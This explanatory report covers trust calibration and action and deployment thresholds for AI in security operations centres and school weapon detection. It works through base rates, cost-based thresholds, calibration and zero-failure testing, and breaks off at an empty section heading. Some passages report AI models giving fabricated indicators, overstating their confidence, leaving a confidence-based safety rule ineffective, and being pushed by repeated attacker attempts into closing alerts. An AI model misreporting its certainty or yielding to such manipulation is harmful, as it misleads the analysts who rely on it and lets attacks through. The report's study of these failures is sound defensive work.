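# Calibrating human trust and deployment thresholds for AI in security operations

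## Security decisions made with AI, and what trust in it means

Security organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate how likely something is to be an attack and to decide where to send their people and defences. Usually an operator, such as an analyst, screener, watch officer or commander, decides how to respond to the AI's output or supervises a system that acts by itself. An operator who accepts wrong output may let an intruder through or send armed police to the wrong place, and one who rejects correct output wastes help the organisation paid for. Calibrating trust means matching an operator's confidence in a system to how well it performs on the task at hand. Setting a deployment threshold means deciding how much evidence of good performance an organisation requires before it uses the system for that task.

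### Four settings

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computer networks. Its detection tools raise an alert when activity matches a suspicious pattern, and analysts sort through the alerts to find the few that matter, a job called triage. *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers* (Albanese, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of a few dozen alerts a day in a small organisation to tens of thousands in a large one. An alert might show, for example, that a laptop has contacted an internet address with a bad reputation. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how analysts at one university investigate such an alert. They check the address against outside reputation services, search the logs for the network address that contacted it, find out which device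 held that network address at the time, and trace the device to its owner. Then they decide whether to close the alert as harmless or treat the laptop as compromised.

Screeners make decisions from images, as when an airport screener looks at an X-ray and decides whether to open a bag. In a growing number of American schools, software scans security camera footage for guns. On 20 October 2025 one such program, Omnilert Gun Detect, flagged a bag of crisps held by a 16-year-old outside Kenwood High School in Maryland. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports the following sequence as alleged in a lawsuit, and no court has ruled on the allegations. Omnilert's own monitoring staff looked at the image and approved the alert. Three officials recognised the crisps and cancelled it within two minutes. More than ten minutes later, the school's principal sent a screenshot from the original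 alert to a police officer based at the school, who forwarded it, and at least six police cars arrived. Officers, many with guns drawn, handcuffed four teenagers. People had twice judged whether the picture justified an armed response, and had reached opposite conclusions.

Intelligence analysts and air defence crews make similar decisions, though far less about them becomes public. A counter-terrorism analyst has to judge whether an intercepted message justifies moving a surveillance team from someone else to the message's author. A watch officer who sees a fast-moving radar track that software has labelled hostile must decide whether to fire at it or treat it as an airliner off its route. In *Trust equals less death*, Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard (2024) interviewed ten people from defence and security, including military pilots, an adviser on gun systems and the head of innovation in a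 counter-terrorism police force. They write that much of the work is too urgent for the user to stop and consider whether the system is reliable.

### What AI does in operations centres in 2026

Of the four settings, the cyber operations centre has the best public documentation of AI in daily use. The newer systems build on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating software behind chatbots. Developers connect an LLM to the centre's search tools so that the program can choose what to look up next, and they call such a program an agent.

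The agent that Banstola and colleagues built for the university's centre runs the chain of lookups and drafts the report that an analyst would otherwise write. It can read the centre's records but cannot change anything, and the analyst closes the ticket. Experienced analysts used it on 108 tickets between April and July 2026. They kept at least part of its text on 91% of the tickets and agreed with its verdict on 67%.

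Elastic, a company that sells security software, has automated more of the work in its own security operations centre. Fixed database queries, which involve no AI, first close the alerts that match well-understood harmless patterns. Specialised agents investigate the rest, and a final agent writes a verdict before any analyst opens the case. The company says an investigation that took a person 30 minutes now takes under three. This is a vendor's figure for its own product, and it measures speed rather than whether the verdicts are correct.

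It is much less clear how often the verdicts are wrong. Albanese and colleagues ran a small openly available model on ten real tickets and found useful threat intelligence in eight. In the other two, the output contained made-up network addresses, file fingerprints or domain names. The agent then fed these into its lookup tools, which made the final report wrong too. Ten tickets are far too few to estimate an error rate. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (October 2026) compares five designs for triage agents and still describes the question of how such agents can support reliable first-line triage as largely unexplored.

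### Estimating threats and allocating defences

Threat estimation is judging how likely an alert, bag or radar track is to be an attack, and resource allocation is deciding where to send a limited number of analysts, patrols or interceptors. Allocation depends on threat estimates, but also on how much harm an attack would do. A 3% chance of an attack on a hospital's patient records may deserve an analyst more than a 10% chance of an attack on a spare laptop. Allocation also depends on whether the resource could stop the attack, since a patrol is wasted at a site where it couldn't.

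An estimate can be checked once the truth comes out. If an analyst investigates an alert, she normally learns whether it was an attack, and over many alerts the centre can compare its estimates with what happened. (This works only for the alerts that somebody looks at. Overloaded analysts often get to a limited number of them, as *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) points out, so the allocation of analysts also settles which estimates anyone ever checks.)

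Allocation is harder to score because nobody sees what the alternative would have led to. Suppose a police commander has one patrol and two railway stations. She sends the patrol to the northern station, and the night passes quietly at both. Perhaps nobody planned an attack, or perhaps an attacker saw the patrol and went home. To tell which, she would need to know how the same night would have gone with the patrol at the southern station. Even an attack at the southern station would not prove the decision wrong, since sending the patrol north may still have been the best choice given what she knew. Attackers also adapt, so last month's record shows where they chose to attack given last month's patrols.

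### Counting the errors

The base rate is the share of all cases that are real threats. Recall is the share of real threats that the system flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real threats. It is easy to confuse with the others because it is calculated over flagged cases, while recall is calculated over real threats and the false alarm rate over harmless cases.

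*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a language model, on 100 alerts, half of them real attacks. The model flagged all 50 attacks, so its recall was 100%. It also flagged 4 of the 50 harmless alerts as attacks, a false alarm rate of 8%. Of its 54 flags, 50 were correct, a precision of about 93%.

The 93% precision depends heavily on the mix of alerts. If only one alert in a hundred were real, and the recall and false alarm rate stayed the same, a hundred alerts would produce one correct flag and about eight wrong ones, and precision would drop to 11%. *SIR-Bench* (2026), another test of security agents, is therefore misleading when it describes the share of harmless alerts correctly dismissed as a "precision proxy", because that share can stand in for precision only while the base rate stays the same.

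Estimating the base rate also takes local knowledge. At the university that Banstola and colleagues studied, the agent repeatedly gave an uncertain rating to alerts about network traffic showing that somebody had opened a tunnel to a machine on the campus network. Analysts closed 15 of these alerts as harmless because they knew that students run their own devices and often set up such tunnels. None of the agent's tools contained that information.

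Weapon detection in schools shows how limited a single rate can be as a measure of accuracy. According to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*, Maryland's inspector general for education found that 99% of the alerts in Baltimore County schools were false, so precision was about 1%. The false alarm rate could still be tiny, because the system scans an enormous number of harmless scenes without raising an alert.

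Recall measured on pictures of guns can overstate how well a system catches shooters. In January 2025 a student shot two others at Antioch High School in Nashville, killing one, while an Omnilert system was running. The company confirmed to Undark, for *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), that he had not brandished the gun in view of any camera running the detection software. This would not count as a miss in a test on pictures of guns, but it surely would for a school that bought the system to catch shooters.

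### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automatic systems, defines trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. This is the standard definition in the field. Reliance is what the operator does with the system's advice. Researchers can ask operators about trust in a questionnaire, but they need a record of decisions to observe reliance.

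A widely cited definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. Some writers treat trust as the behaviour itself. Lee and See object that this confuses trust with everything else that affects what people do. In their account, trust is an attitude shaped by beliefs about a system. It shapes an intention, which leads to action only if circumstances allow, and workload and self-confidence also affect the process. An analyst may accept every verdict on a busy night because she has no time to check any of them, and training her to be more sceptical would not help much. Anyone trying to fix a problem in an operations centre therefore has good reason to distinguish trust from intention and behaviour.

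Reliance is appropriate when the operator follows correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, and they cite paper mill operators who refused to use automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. At Kenwood, the three officials who cancelled the alert relied on the system appropriately. The principal's case is less certain because school officials have said she did not know about the cancellation. If so, the failure was partly one of communication.

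A system's trustworthiness is the extent to which it deserves trust, regardless of how anyone feels about it. An analyst who works on human-machine teams told Salehi Fathabadi and Leonard that "you can say you don't trust something, but you could acknowledge it is trustworthy". People can also trust a system that may not deserve it. A respondent with 23 years in the air force described trusting things because someone above him in the chain of command had told him to. Such trust may be justified, but it doesn't show whether the equipment is trustworthy.

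### Calibration and thresholds

When confidence scores are calibrated probabilities, they match how often alerts are right, so of all alerts scored 20%, about 20% are real threats. According to the lawsuit, the Kenwood alert had a confidence score of 90%. If that score were calibrated, about nine in ten alerts with the same score would show a real gun. But 99% of the district's alerts were false, so this could be true only if nearly all the other alerts had very low scores. That seems unlikely for alerts meant to reach the police.

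Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on the task. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They add that trust should differ between a system's strong and weak functions. An operator who trusts both almost equally has what they call poor resolution, even if her trust is about right on average.

Well-calibrated scores don't guarantee well-calibrated trust, or the reverse. An analyst may ignore scores that are perfectly calibrated, and an experienced analyst may handle inflated scores well because she has learned that a 90% score from this tool means the alert is worth a look. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reviews studies that found analysts' behaviour depends on how a system presents its alerts and confidence as well as on its accuracy. Better scores alone may therefore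 not lead to better decisions.

An action threshold is the probability of a threat above which the organisation responds in a given way to a single case. Each response has its own threshold, which should depend on how bad it would be to respond to a false alarm and how bad it would be to not respond to a real threat. Asking someone to look at a camera image takes seconds and makes sense at a low probability, while sending armed officers to a group of teenagers requires a much higher one.

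A deployment threshold is the evidence of performance that an organisation requires before it may use a whole system for a given task. The students' lawsuit raises a question about this threshold, because it seeks an order to stop the school system from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols. Moving the action threshold cannot settle whether the alerts, and the people handling them, are good enough to be part of the process.

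### A fictional hospital group

A fictional hospital group has its own operations centre. Security tools across its hospitals produce 10,000 alerts a day. An AI detector reads each alert and either flags it for the analysts or leaves it alone. If the analysts believe a flagged alert is a real attack, they isolate the laptop involved, cutting it off from the network.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
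| Alerts a day | 10,000 |
| Real attacks among them | 10 |
| Real attacks that the detector flags (recall) | 90% |
| Harmless alerts that it flags (false alarm rate) | 1% |
| Cost of a missed attack | €50,000 |
| Cost of wrongly isolating a laptop | €500 |

The base rate is thus 0.1%, or one alert in a thousand. The detector is a good one by the standard of people doing similar work. *SIR-Bench* puts experienced human analysts at 85–90% recall, with 70–80% of harmless alerts correctly dismissed, which amounts to a false alarm rate of 20–30%. (The comparison is loose, since those analysts probably saw a different mix of alerts.)

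Both costs are simplified averages. A missed attack may do no damage or may shut down a hospital. *SIR-Bench* treats a false alarm as wasted analyst time with no direct harm to security, but the €500 here also covers the work interrupted when a nurse loses access to patient records mid-shift.

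## Setting the probability of a threat at which to act

### How often a flag is right

The hospital group's detector receives 10,000 alerts a day. Ten are real attacks, and the detector flags 9 of them. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless alerts, or about 100. The analysts therefore receive about 109 flagged alerts a day, of which 9 are real, so precision is 8.3%.

When attacks are rare, the alarms from a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false alarm rate are real far less often than many people would expect. Overlooking that rarity is known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Suppose a detector catches all 20 of those records. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, it can raise a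 false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000. If it raises one on every thousandth harmless record, about 2% of its alarms are real.

Recall affects precision much less than the false alarm rate does. In Axelsson's example, cutting recall from 100% to 70% at the lower false alarm rate only reduces precision from 66% to 58%. For the hospital group, a detector that caught all ten attacks would have a precision of 9.1%, while one that still missed an attack a day but had a false alarm rate of 0.1% would reach 47%.

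Axelsson expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate. This was a guess based on research in places like power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run such experiments in intrusion detection.

Responding to an alert may still be right when precision is low. Whether an 8.3% chance of an attack is enough to act on depends on the costs of responding and of missing an attack. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare, but that ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise.

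### The threshold formula

Let $p$ be the probability that an alert is a real attack. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of responding to a harmless alert (a false positive) and $C_{FN}$ the cost of failing to respond to a real one (a false negative). Responding costs $(1-p) \times C_{FP}$ on average, because the money is wasted only when the alert is harmless. Not responding costs $p \times C_{FN}$ on average. Responding is cheaper when

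$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

and the right-hand side is the action threshold.

Wrongly isolating a laptop costs €500 and missing an attack costs €50,000, so analysts should isolate a laptop when the probability of an attack is above 500 / 50,500, or about 1%. A flagged alert has an 8.3% probability of being a real attack, which is well above that threshold. The expected cost is about €4,100 if the laptop stays connected and about €460 if it is isolated. The analysts should therefore isolate it, even though eleven out of twelve such laptops turn out to be clean.

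Now suppose the alert concerns the server that holds the patient records. Wrongly isolating it costs €200,000, because staff in every hospital lose access to the records. If a missed attack still costs €50,000, the threshold is 200,000 / 250,000, or 80%. The same 8.3% alert justifies isolating a laptop and comes nowhere near justifying isolating the server. (The analysts could also investigate before deciding.)

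A detector also has to beat the simple policies that need no detector. Drummond and Holte, in *Severe Class Imbalance*, argue that when one kind of case is very rare, a classifier is useful only if it clearly outperforms a trivial rule such as always choosing the common answer. If all the hospital group's alerts concern laptops, never isolating a laptop costs €500,000 a day in missed attacks. Isolating one after every alert costs about €5 million a day. Isolating one only after a flag costs about €100,000 a day, split equally between the one missed attack and the 100 clean laptops isolated.

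### Two assumptions behind the formula

This version of the formula assumes that acting in time prevents the whole loss and that a correct action does no harm. Neither assumption is quite true. By the time analysts isolate a nurse's laptop, the attacker may already have copied some files, and the nurse loses the use of the laptop whether or not it was compromised.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general formula that also includes the costs of correct decisions. It replaces $C_{FN}$ with the amount that acting on a real attack saves. Suppose isolating a compromised laptop also costs €500 and prevents only 60% of the €50,000 loss. Isolation then saves €29,500, and the threshold rises from 1% to 1.7%. The probability that a flagged alert is a real attack is still far above that.

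The 80% threshold for the server holds only under the second assumption, that a correct isolation costs nothing. If taking the server offline costs €200,000 even when the attack is real, and the attack would have cost €50,000, isolating it loses money even when the analysts are certain. If an attack on the patient records would cost €1 million, which seems more realistic for a hospital group, the threshold would be 20% with the cost of the outage included.

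Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. An analyst who counts a missed attack as a €50,000 loss and a caught one as a €50,000 gain counts the same money twice, which halves the laptop threshold. Elkan recommends comparing every outcome with the situation just before the decision.

### Checking that a score is a probability

The formula requires a probability as input, but many systems produce scores that look like probabilities and aren't. If only 30% of the alerts that a detector scores at 85% are real, a hospital that trusted the score and isolated its records server after each of these alerts would be wrong seven times out of ten.

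A reliability diagram shows whether scores are calibrated. The evaluator groups past alerts by score, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots the share of each group that were real threats against the group's average score. If the system is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. If it is overconfident, the points at high scores fall below it.

Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as a single number, the average gap between score and actual share, with each group weighted by its number of alerts. This weighting can hide a serious fault when attacks are rare. Suppose the hospital group's detector scores its 109 flagged alerts at 90%, when only 8.3% are real, and scores all the others correctly at about 0.01%. The gap for flagged alerts is 82 percentage points, but they make up only 1.1% of all alerts, so the ECE is about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. That looks excellent,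 but a hospital that trusted the 90% scores would isolate the server for harmless alerts about 100 times a day.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that in medical diagnosis, a forecast that gives every patient the average risk is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to treat. The paper also shows that for a single decision, scores need to be right only around the threshold. If the threshold is 1%, a score of 40% that should be 60% does no harm. The hospital group should therefore check the diagram near 1% for laptops and near 80% for the server.

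Developers can often correct poor calibration without retraining the system, by fitting a rescaling of its scores to labelled alerts that were not used in training. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to observed frequencies. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, which needs more data but can follow more irregular shapes. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by one constant, which pulls overconfident scores towards the middle.

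None of these methods can rank a real attack above a harmless alert that the system originally scored higher. They change what the scores mean but do not make the detector better at telling attacks from harmless alerts. For systems that rank cases well but give poor probabilities, Elkan mentions the shortcut of finding by trial the raw score that works like the right probability threshold.

### Confidence stated by language models

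An LLM can state how confident it is in a verdict, but that number may not be suitable to put straight into the formula. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that the number is just more generated text. On this view, training teaches a model what confident writing looks like, but not whether confident writers tend to be correct.

Recent measurements mostly support the objection. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models asked for their confidence as a percentage gave a figure near the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), one larger model answered "100" in 292 of 296 valid responses on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. If a model gives a set of security alerts the same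 score, no threshold can separate them.

A model's internal activity may be a better guide to its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy in models' internal activity, and this information was almost unrelated to the confidence the models expressed. Reading it requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents a model over the internet normally doesn't have.

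*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models act on their own stated confidence. It cites studies from 2022 to 2025 that found such confidence reasonably well calibrated, so the evidence on calibration is mixed. In the experiment, a model could answer a question or abstain. A correct answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost a number of points that the researchers varied up to 100. The threshold formula applies here too, so at a penalty of 100 points a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident.

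The models kept answering almost every question as the penalty rose. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.47 to 0.85. All ten models scored better when the researchers, rather than the models, applied the formula to the stated confidence, but they still scored below zero, which is worse than never answering. The test used 2025 models, many of them small, and exam questions rather than security alerts, so newer models on real alerts might do better.

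The result still casts doubt on the common practice of describing the costs of errors in a security agent's instructions. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, the prompt for the triage agent's final judging step states that a missed attack costs substantially more than a needless escalation, and tells the model to reserve confidence of 0.8 or more for verdicts that the evidence directly supports. If models barely respond to an explicit penalty in points, a hospital shouldn't count on them to turn "substantially more" into a 1% threshold. It is safer to have ordinary software compare a tested score with a threshold the hospital has chosen.

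A threshold can also enter a system without anyone choosing it. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained a small model to triage alerts in a mostly simulated company network by rewarding good verdicts. The rewards favored closing any alert with less than a 40% chance of being an attack, whereas the hospital group would isolate a laptop at 1%. Canale's training examples also gave a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, and the trained models output 0.9 every time. As a result, a safety rule that let the model close alerts only at a confidence of 0.9 or more never prevented it from closing one.

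The best evidence from real alerts comes from the security company CrowdStrike. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) trained an LLM to classify alerts as malicious or benign, using about 388,000 human-labelled alerts from Windows computers. The model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Because that reasoning already points to one verdict, the probability the model assigns to the final word is close to 100% even when it is wrong.

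The researchers therefore trained a second model to read the alert, the reasoning and the verdict, and to estimate the probability that the verdict was correct. They set the threshold for closing alerts automatically so that 98% of closed alerts would be harmless, a level analysts had said they would be comfortable with. No alert reached the threshold when the second model was untrained, but after training, the system could close 65% of the harmless alerts in the test. However, the test alerts came from a later week than those used to set the threshold, and only 90.8% of the closed ones were harmless, which raised the share of real threats among them from 2% to about 9%. A simpler model that gave verdicts without reasoning lost much less precision, falling from 98.9% to 98.3%, but it closed only 22% of the harmless alerts.

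### A simulated test of the threshold

Chowdhury and Tanvir, in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (January 2026), applied the formula to UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic with labelled attacks. They treated each traffic record as an alert that an analyst could escalate or close. Two standard classifiers estimated the probability of an attack: logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees. They weighted a missed attack ten times as heavily as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 1/11, or 9.1%.

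The comparison covered three rules for escalating alerts. The first escalated alerts with a raw score of at least 50%. The second required a raw score of at least 70% and represented an analyst who trusts high confidence too much. The third used calibrated scores and the 9.1% threshold.

| Classifier | Escalate at | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50%, raw | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
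| Logistic regression | 70%, raw | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | 9.1%, calibrated | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | 50%, raw | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | 70%, raw | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | 9.1%, calibrated | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The third rule had a far lower cost with both classifiers, and the authors say its cost stayed the lowest as they varied the cost ratio from 5:1 to 20:1. They also say the 70% rule did worse than the 50% rule, but this is true only of logistic regression. With the random forest, the 70% rule had a slightly lower cost.

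The "analysts" were the fixed rules, not people, and a study with 40 participants was still only planned. The results therefore don't show how people respond when they see a calibrated score on a screen.

Even as a test of the formula, the experiment is weaker than it appears from the table. The third rule changed both the threshold and the calibration, so we can't tell how much calibration contributed. I expect most of the gain came from the lower threshold. As a safeguard, the rule also escalated any alert with a calibrated score between 45% and 55%, but this never changed a decision because those alerts were already far above the 9.1% threshold. The paper also does not report the cost of escalating everything. That policy misses no attacks and costs one unit per harmless record, so it would have cost less than the calibrated logistic regression if the test contained fewer than 43,256 harmless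 records.

### Costs that nobody can price

Nobody knows what the average missed attack costs a hospital group, and the €50,000 is invented. The usual remedy is to try a range of costs, an approach that Drummond and Holte (2005) discuss for comparing classifiers. Often the decision doesn't depend on the exact cost. If a flagged alert has an 8.3% chance of being real, isolating the laptop is worthwhile as long as a missed attack costs more than about €5,600. An unflagged alert has about a 0.01% chance of being real, so isolating the laptop is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs nearly €5 million. If the cost is anywhere between those two figures, the hospital should isolate the flagged laptops and leave the others alone.

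The decision is harder for the server. Even if a correct isolation cost nothing, isolating the server at 8.3% would make sense only if a missed attack cost more than about €2.2 million. A serious attack on patient records might well cost that much, so here the hospital's managers have to debate the cost of a missed attack. Costs also differ from case to case. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment, where the loss from fraud depends on the size of the payment. Similarly, a laptop in an operating theatre needs a higher threshold than one in the accounts office.

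People wouldn't agree on a price for some harms, such as officers pointing guns at teenagers or a shooter getting into a school, but the formula can still show what a policy implies. About 1% of the weapon alerts in Baltimore County schools were real. Sending armed police to every alert would make sense only if failing to respond to a real gun were at least 99 times as bad as an armed response to a harmless pupil. Whether to accept that ratio is the right question for parents to debate, though they would disagree about the answer.

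### Attackers who learn the threshold

Attackers can change their behaviour to lower their scores, which the formula doesn't account for. It treats the probability of an attack as a fact about the alert, like the probability that a patient has a disease. If attackers learn roughly where the threshold is, they can keep each step of an attack just below it. Alerts in that range then contain more attacks than their scores suggest, and a reliability diagram drawn from last month's alerts won't show the change. In Canale's simulation, attackers who saw only a language model's verdicts and could try again got it to close alerts it had initially passed on to analysts.

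Keeping the threshold secret helps only until an attacker has made enough attempts to guess it. The hospital could also have analysts check a random sample of the alerts below the threshold. This would make staying below it riskier for an attacker and would show whether the scores were still accurate. But only about one in 9,900 of these alerts is real, so checking 100 a day would find an attack about once every three months. It makes more sense to concentrate the checks just below the threshold, where an attacker who knows it would aim.

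Attackers can also exploit false alarms. Axelsson cites advice from 1948 that the best time to get past an electronic alarm is during normal working hours, when staff are used to it going off by mistake.

### Base rates that move

When attacks become more common, the action threshold stays the same because it depends only on costs, but a flagged alert is more likely to be real. Suppose a criminal group targets the hospitals and the number of real attacks rises from 10 to 100 a day, while the total number of alerts stays at 10,000. The detector now flags 90 real attacks and 99 harmless alerts, so precision rises from 8.3% to 48%. An analyst who still assumed that only one flag in twelve was real would badly underestimate the danger.

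Elkan gives a formula for correcting a score when the base rate changes, which is simplest in odds. Convert the score to odds, divide by the odds of an attack in the data used to calibrate the score, and multiply by the odds of an attack where the system is now in use. Suppose a model calibrated on an equal mix of attacks and harmless alerts gives an alert a score of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The odds of an attack were 1 to 1 in the calibration data and are 1 to 999 in the hospital group. The corrected odds are therefore 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%, which is just below the threshold for isolating a laptop.

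Mixes like this are common in tests of security agents. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, half the alerts in the first test set were real, as were 5 of the 35 in the second. The correction works only if attacks and harmless alerts look the same as before and only their proportions have changed. A new criminal group often brings new methods, and the hospital then needs fresh labelled alerts. If the hospital can at least estimate how far the base rate is likely to move, Flores and colleagues recommend checking calibration over the whole corresponding range of scores.

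Harmless activity changes too. Canale tested a malware detector on eleven months of files that were newer than its training data. Its threshold was meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files, but in two of those months it flagged 0.35% and 0.62%. The detector still ranked malware above harmless files almost perfectly. If the hospital group's false alarm rate also rose about sixfold, as in the worse of those months, its analysts would get about 620 false flags a day and precision would fall to 1.4%. That is still above the 1% threshold, but isolating 620 clean laptops a day would surely cost more than €500 each, because wards would run out of spares. Canale recommends monitoring how many alerts a threshold produces rather than how well the detector ranks cases. A hospital can count its flags every evening, long before it knows which were real.

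## Testing how often the system is right

The hospital group's calculations depend on its detector's recall, measured at 90%, and its false alarm rate, measured at 1%. The group can measure the false alarm rate quickly because it receives 9,990 harmless alerts a day. Measuring recall takes much longer because it requires real attacks, and the group sees only ten a day.

### How many attacks a test needs

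Suppose the group wants to show that a new detector has a recall of at least 99%. If its true recall is $r$, and each attack is independent of the others, the probability that it catches $n$ attacks in a row is $r^n$. A detector with 98% recall would catch 100 attacks in a row 13% of the time, so a clean record over 100 attacks is weak evidence. The group needs so many attacks that a detector with a recall below 99% would get through them without a miss less than 5% of the time:

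$$r^n = 0.05 \quad\text{so}\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln r}$$

For a recall of 99%, this gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299 attacks. For 99.9%, it gives 2,995. Solving for $r$ instead shows how much recall a test with no missed attacks supports.

| Attacks caught without a miss | Recall supported at 95% confidence | Time at ten attacks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | half a day |
| 20 | 86% | 2 days |
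| 59 | 95% | 6 days |
| 299 | 99% | 30 days |
| 2,995 | 99.9% | 300 days |

The method comes from mechanical and electrical engineering, where it is used to certify that a part is reliable, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) explains. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with a useful approximation called the rule of three, which says that after $n$ trials without a failure, the failure rate is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. This means that a detector with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing the test, not that this particular detector has a 95% chance of being good enough.

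A good detector can easily fail this test, since one with a true recall of 99.5% would catch 299 attacks in a row only 22% of the time. If the group allows one miss, it needs 473 attacks to support the same claim, and *CORE-RL* (2026) notes that the required number of attacks grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches the limit. The group must set the number of attacks and the permitted misses in advance. If it repeated the 299-attack test until the detector passed, a detector with exactly 99% recall would have a 40% chance of passing within ten tries.

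Estimating the miss rate takes more data than setting an upper limit on it. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), written for speaker recognition, recommends observing at least 30 errors as a rule of thumb. The hospital group's present detector misses one attack a day, so collecting 30 misses would take a month. With a detector that has 99% recall, it would take 300 days.

Even at ten attacks a day, serious ones are rare. If one in 300 is an attempt to shut down a hospital, the group sees about one such attempt a month and would need about 25 years to see 299. A detector could miss every attempt to shut down a hospital and still have an overall recall above 99%.

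### A system required to miss nothing

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) requires a triage system to have 100% recall. An LLM triages alerts by following a written guide. A model then reads the mistakes and rewrites the guide, and the process repeats. The system picks the most accurate version of the guide among those that miss no threats in 100 past alerts. If no version qualifies, people keep handling all the alerts.

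The researchers used four types of alert from a large company's operations centre and tested each guide on 150 later alerts. The table gives averages over three runs, and its last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Alert type | Threats among the 150 | Recall | Recall supported at 95% confidence | Harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 66 | 100% | 96% | 34% |
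| Suspicious programs | 60 | 81% | about 70% | 76% |
| Theft of login credentials | 19 | 100% | 85% | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 55% | 98% |

None of these samples could support a claim of 99% recall, let alone 100%. The last row, which looks best with no misses and hardly any harmless alerts left over, covers only five attacks. A system that missed four attacks in ten would still catch all five about 8% of the time. The perfect recall on the 100 past alerts is not evidence, because the system discarded every guide that fell short of it. Running the system three times adds little evidence, because the runs share the same threats.

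Chen and colleagues compare their recall of 81% on suspicious programs with 49% and 58% for two other methods of rewriting instructions. However, the same model with no guide caught 77%, so the guide helped it catch two more of the 60 threats.

### Attacks missing from the record

Recall is the share of all real attacks that a system catches, and nobody has a complete list of real attacks. Suppose the hospital group's records for a month contain 300 attacks, of which a detector flagged 297, so its recall appears to be 99%. If another 100 attacks got past both the detector and the analysts, recall was really 74%. Some attacks also never raise an alert, so a system that sorts alerts cannot catch them.

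Other attacks raise alerts that nobody investigates. One of the group's ten daily attacks is among the 9,891 alerts that the detector doesn't flag. The group never records that attack, so the detector's recall is 100% according to the group's own records.

The random checks that help against attackers who know the threshold would also fill this gap, but using them to test recall takes a lot of work. If the detector catches nine attacks a day, a recall of 99% means it misses about one every eleven days. To support a claim of 99% recall, analysts would have to check about 326,000 unflagged alerts without finding any attacks, which would take nine years at 100 alerts a day.

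Analysts can do less checking if they sample more heavily from the alerts likely to be missed attacks, as long as they record each alert's chance of being picked. If they check one in ten of the alerts just below the threshold and one in a thousand of the rest, each attack found in the first group stands for ten attacks and each one found in the second stands for a thousand. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a related method on mathematics questions. The method learns which questions a model tends to get wrong and concentrates the test on those, which gave precise estimates for models that failed between one question in a thousand and one in ten thousand. Concentrating checks this way should work less well for attacks where nobody expected them, because a single discovery there changes the whole estimate.

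Labels can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues took theirs from the analysts' everyday decisions, so if an analyst had closed a real attack as harmless, the test would count a system's correct detection as a false alarm.

### Many alerts from few attacks

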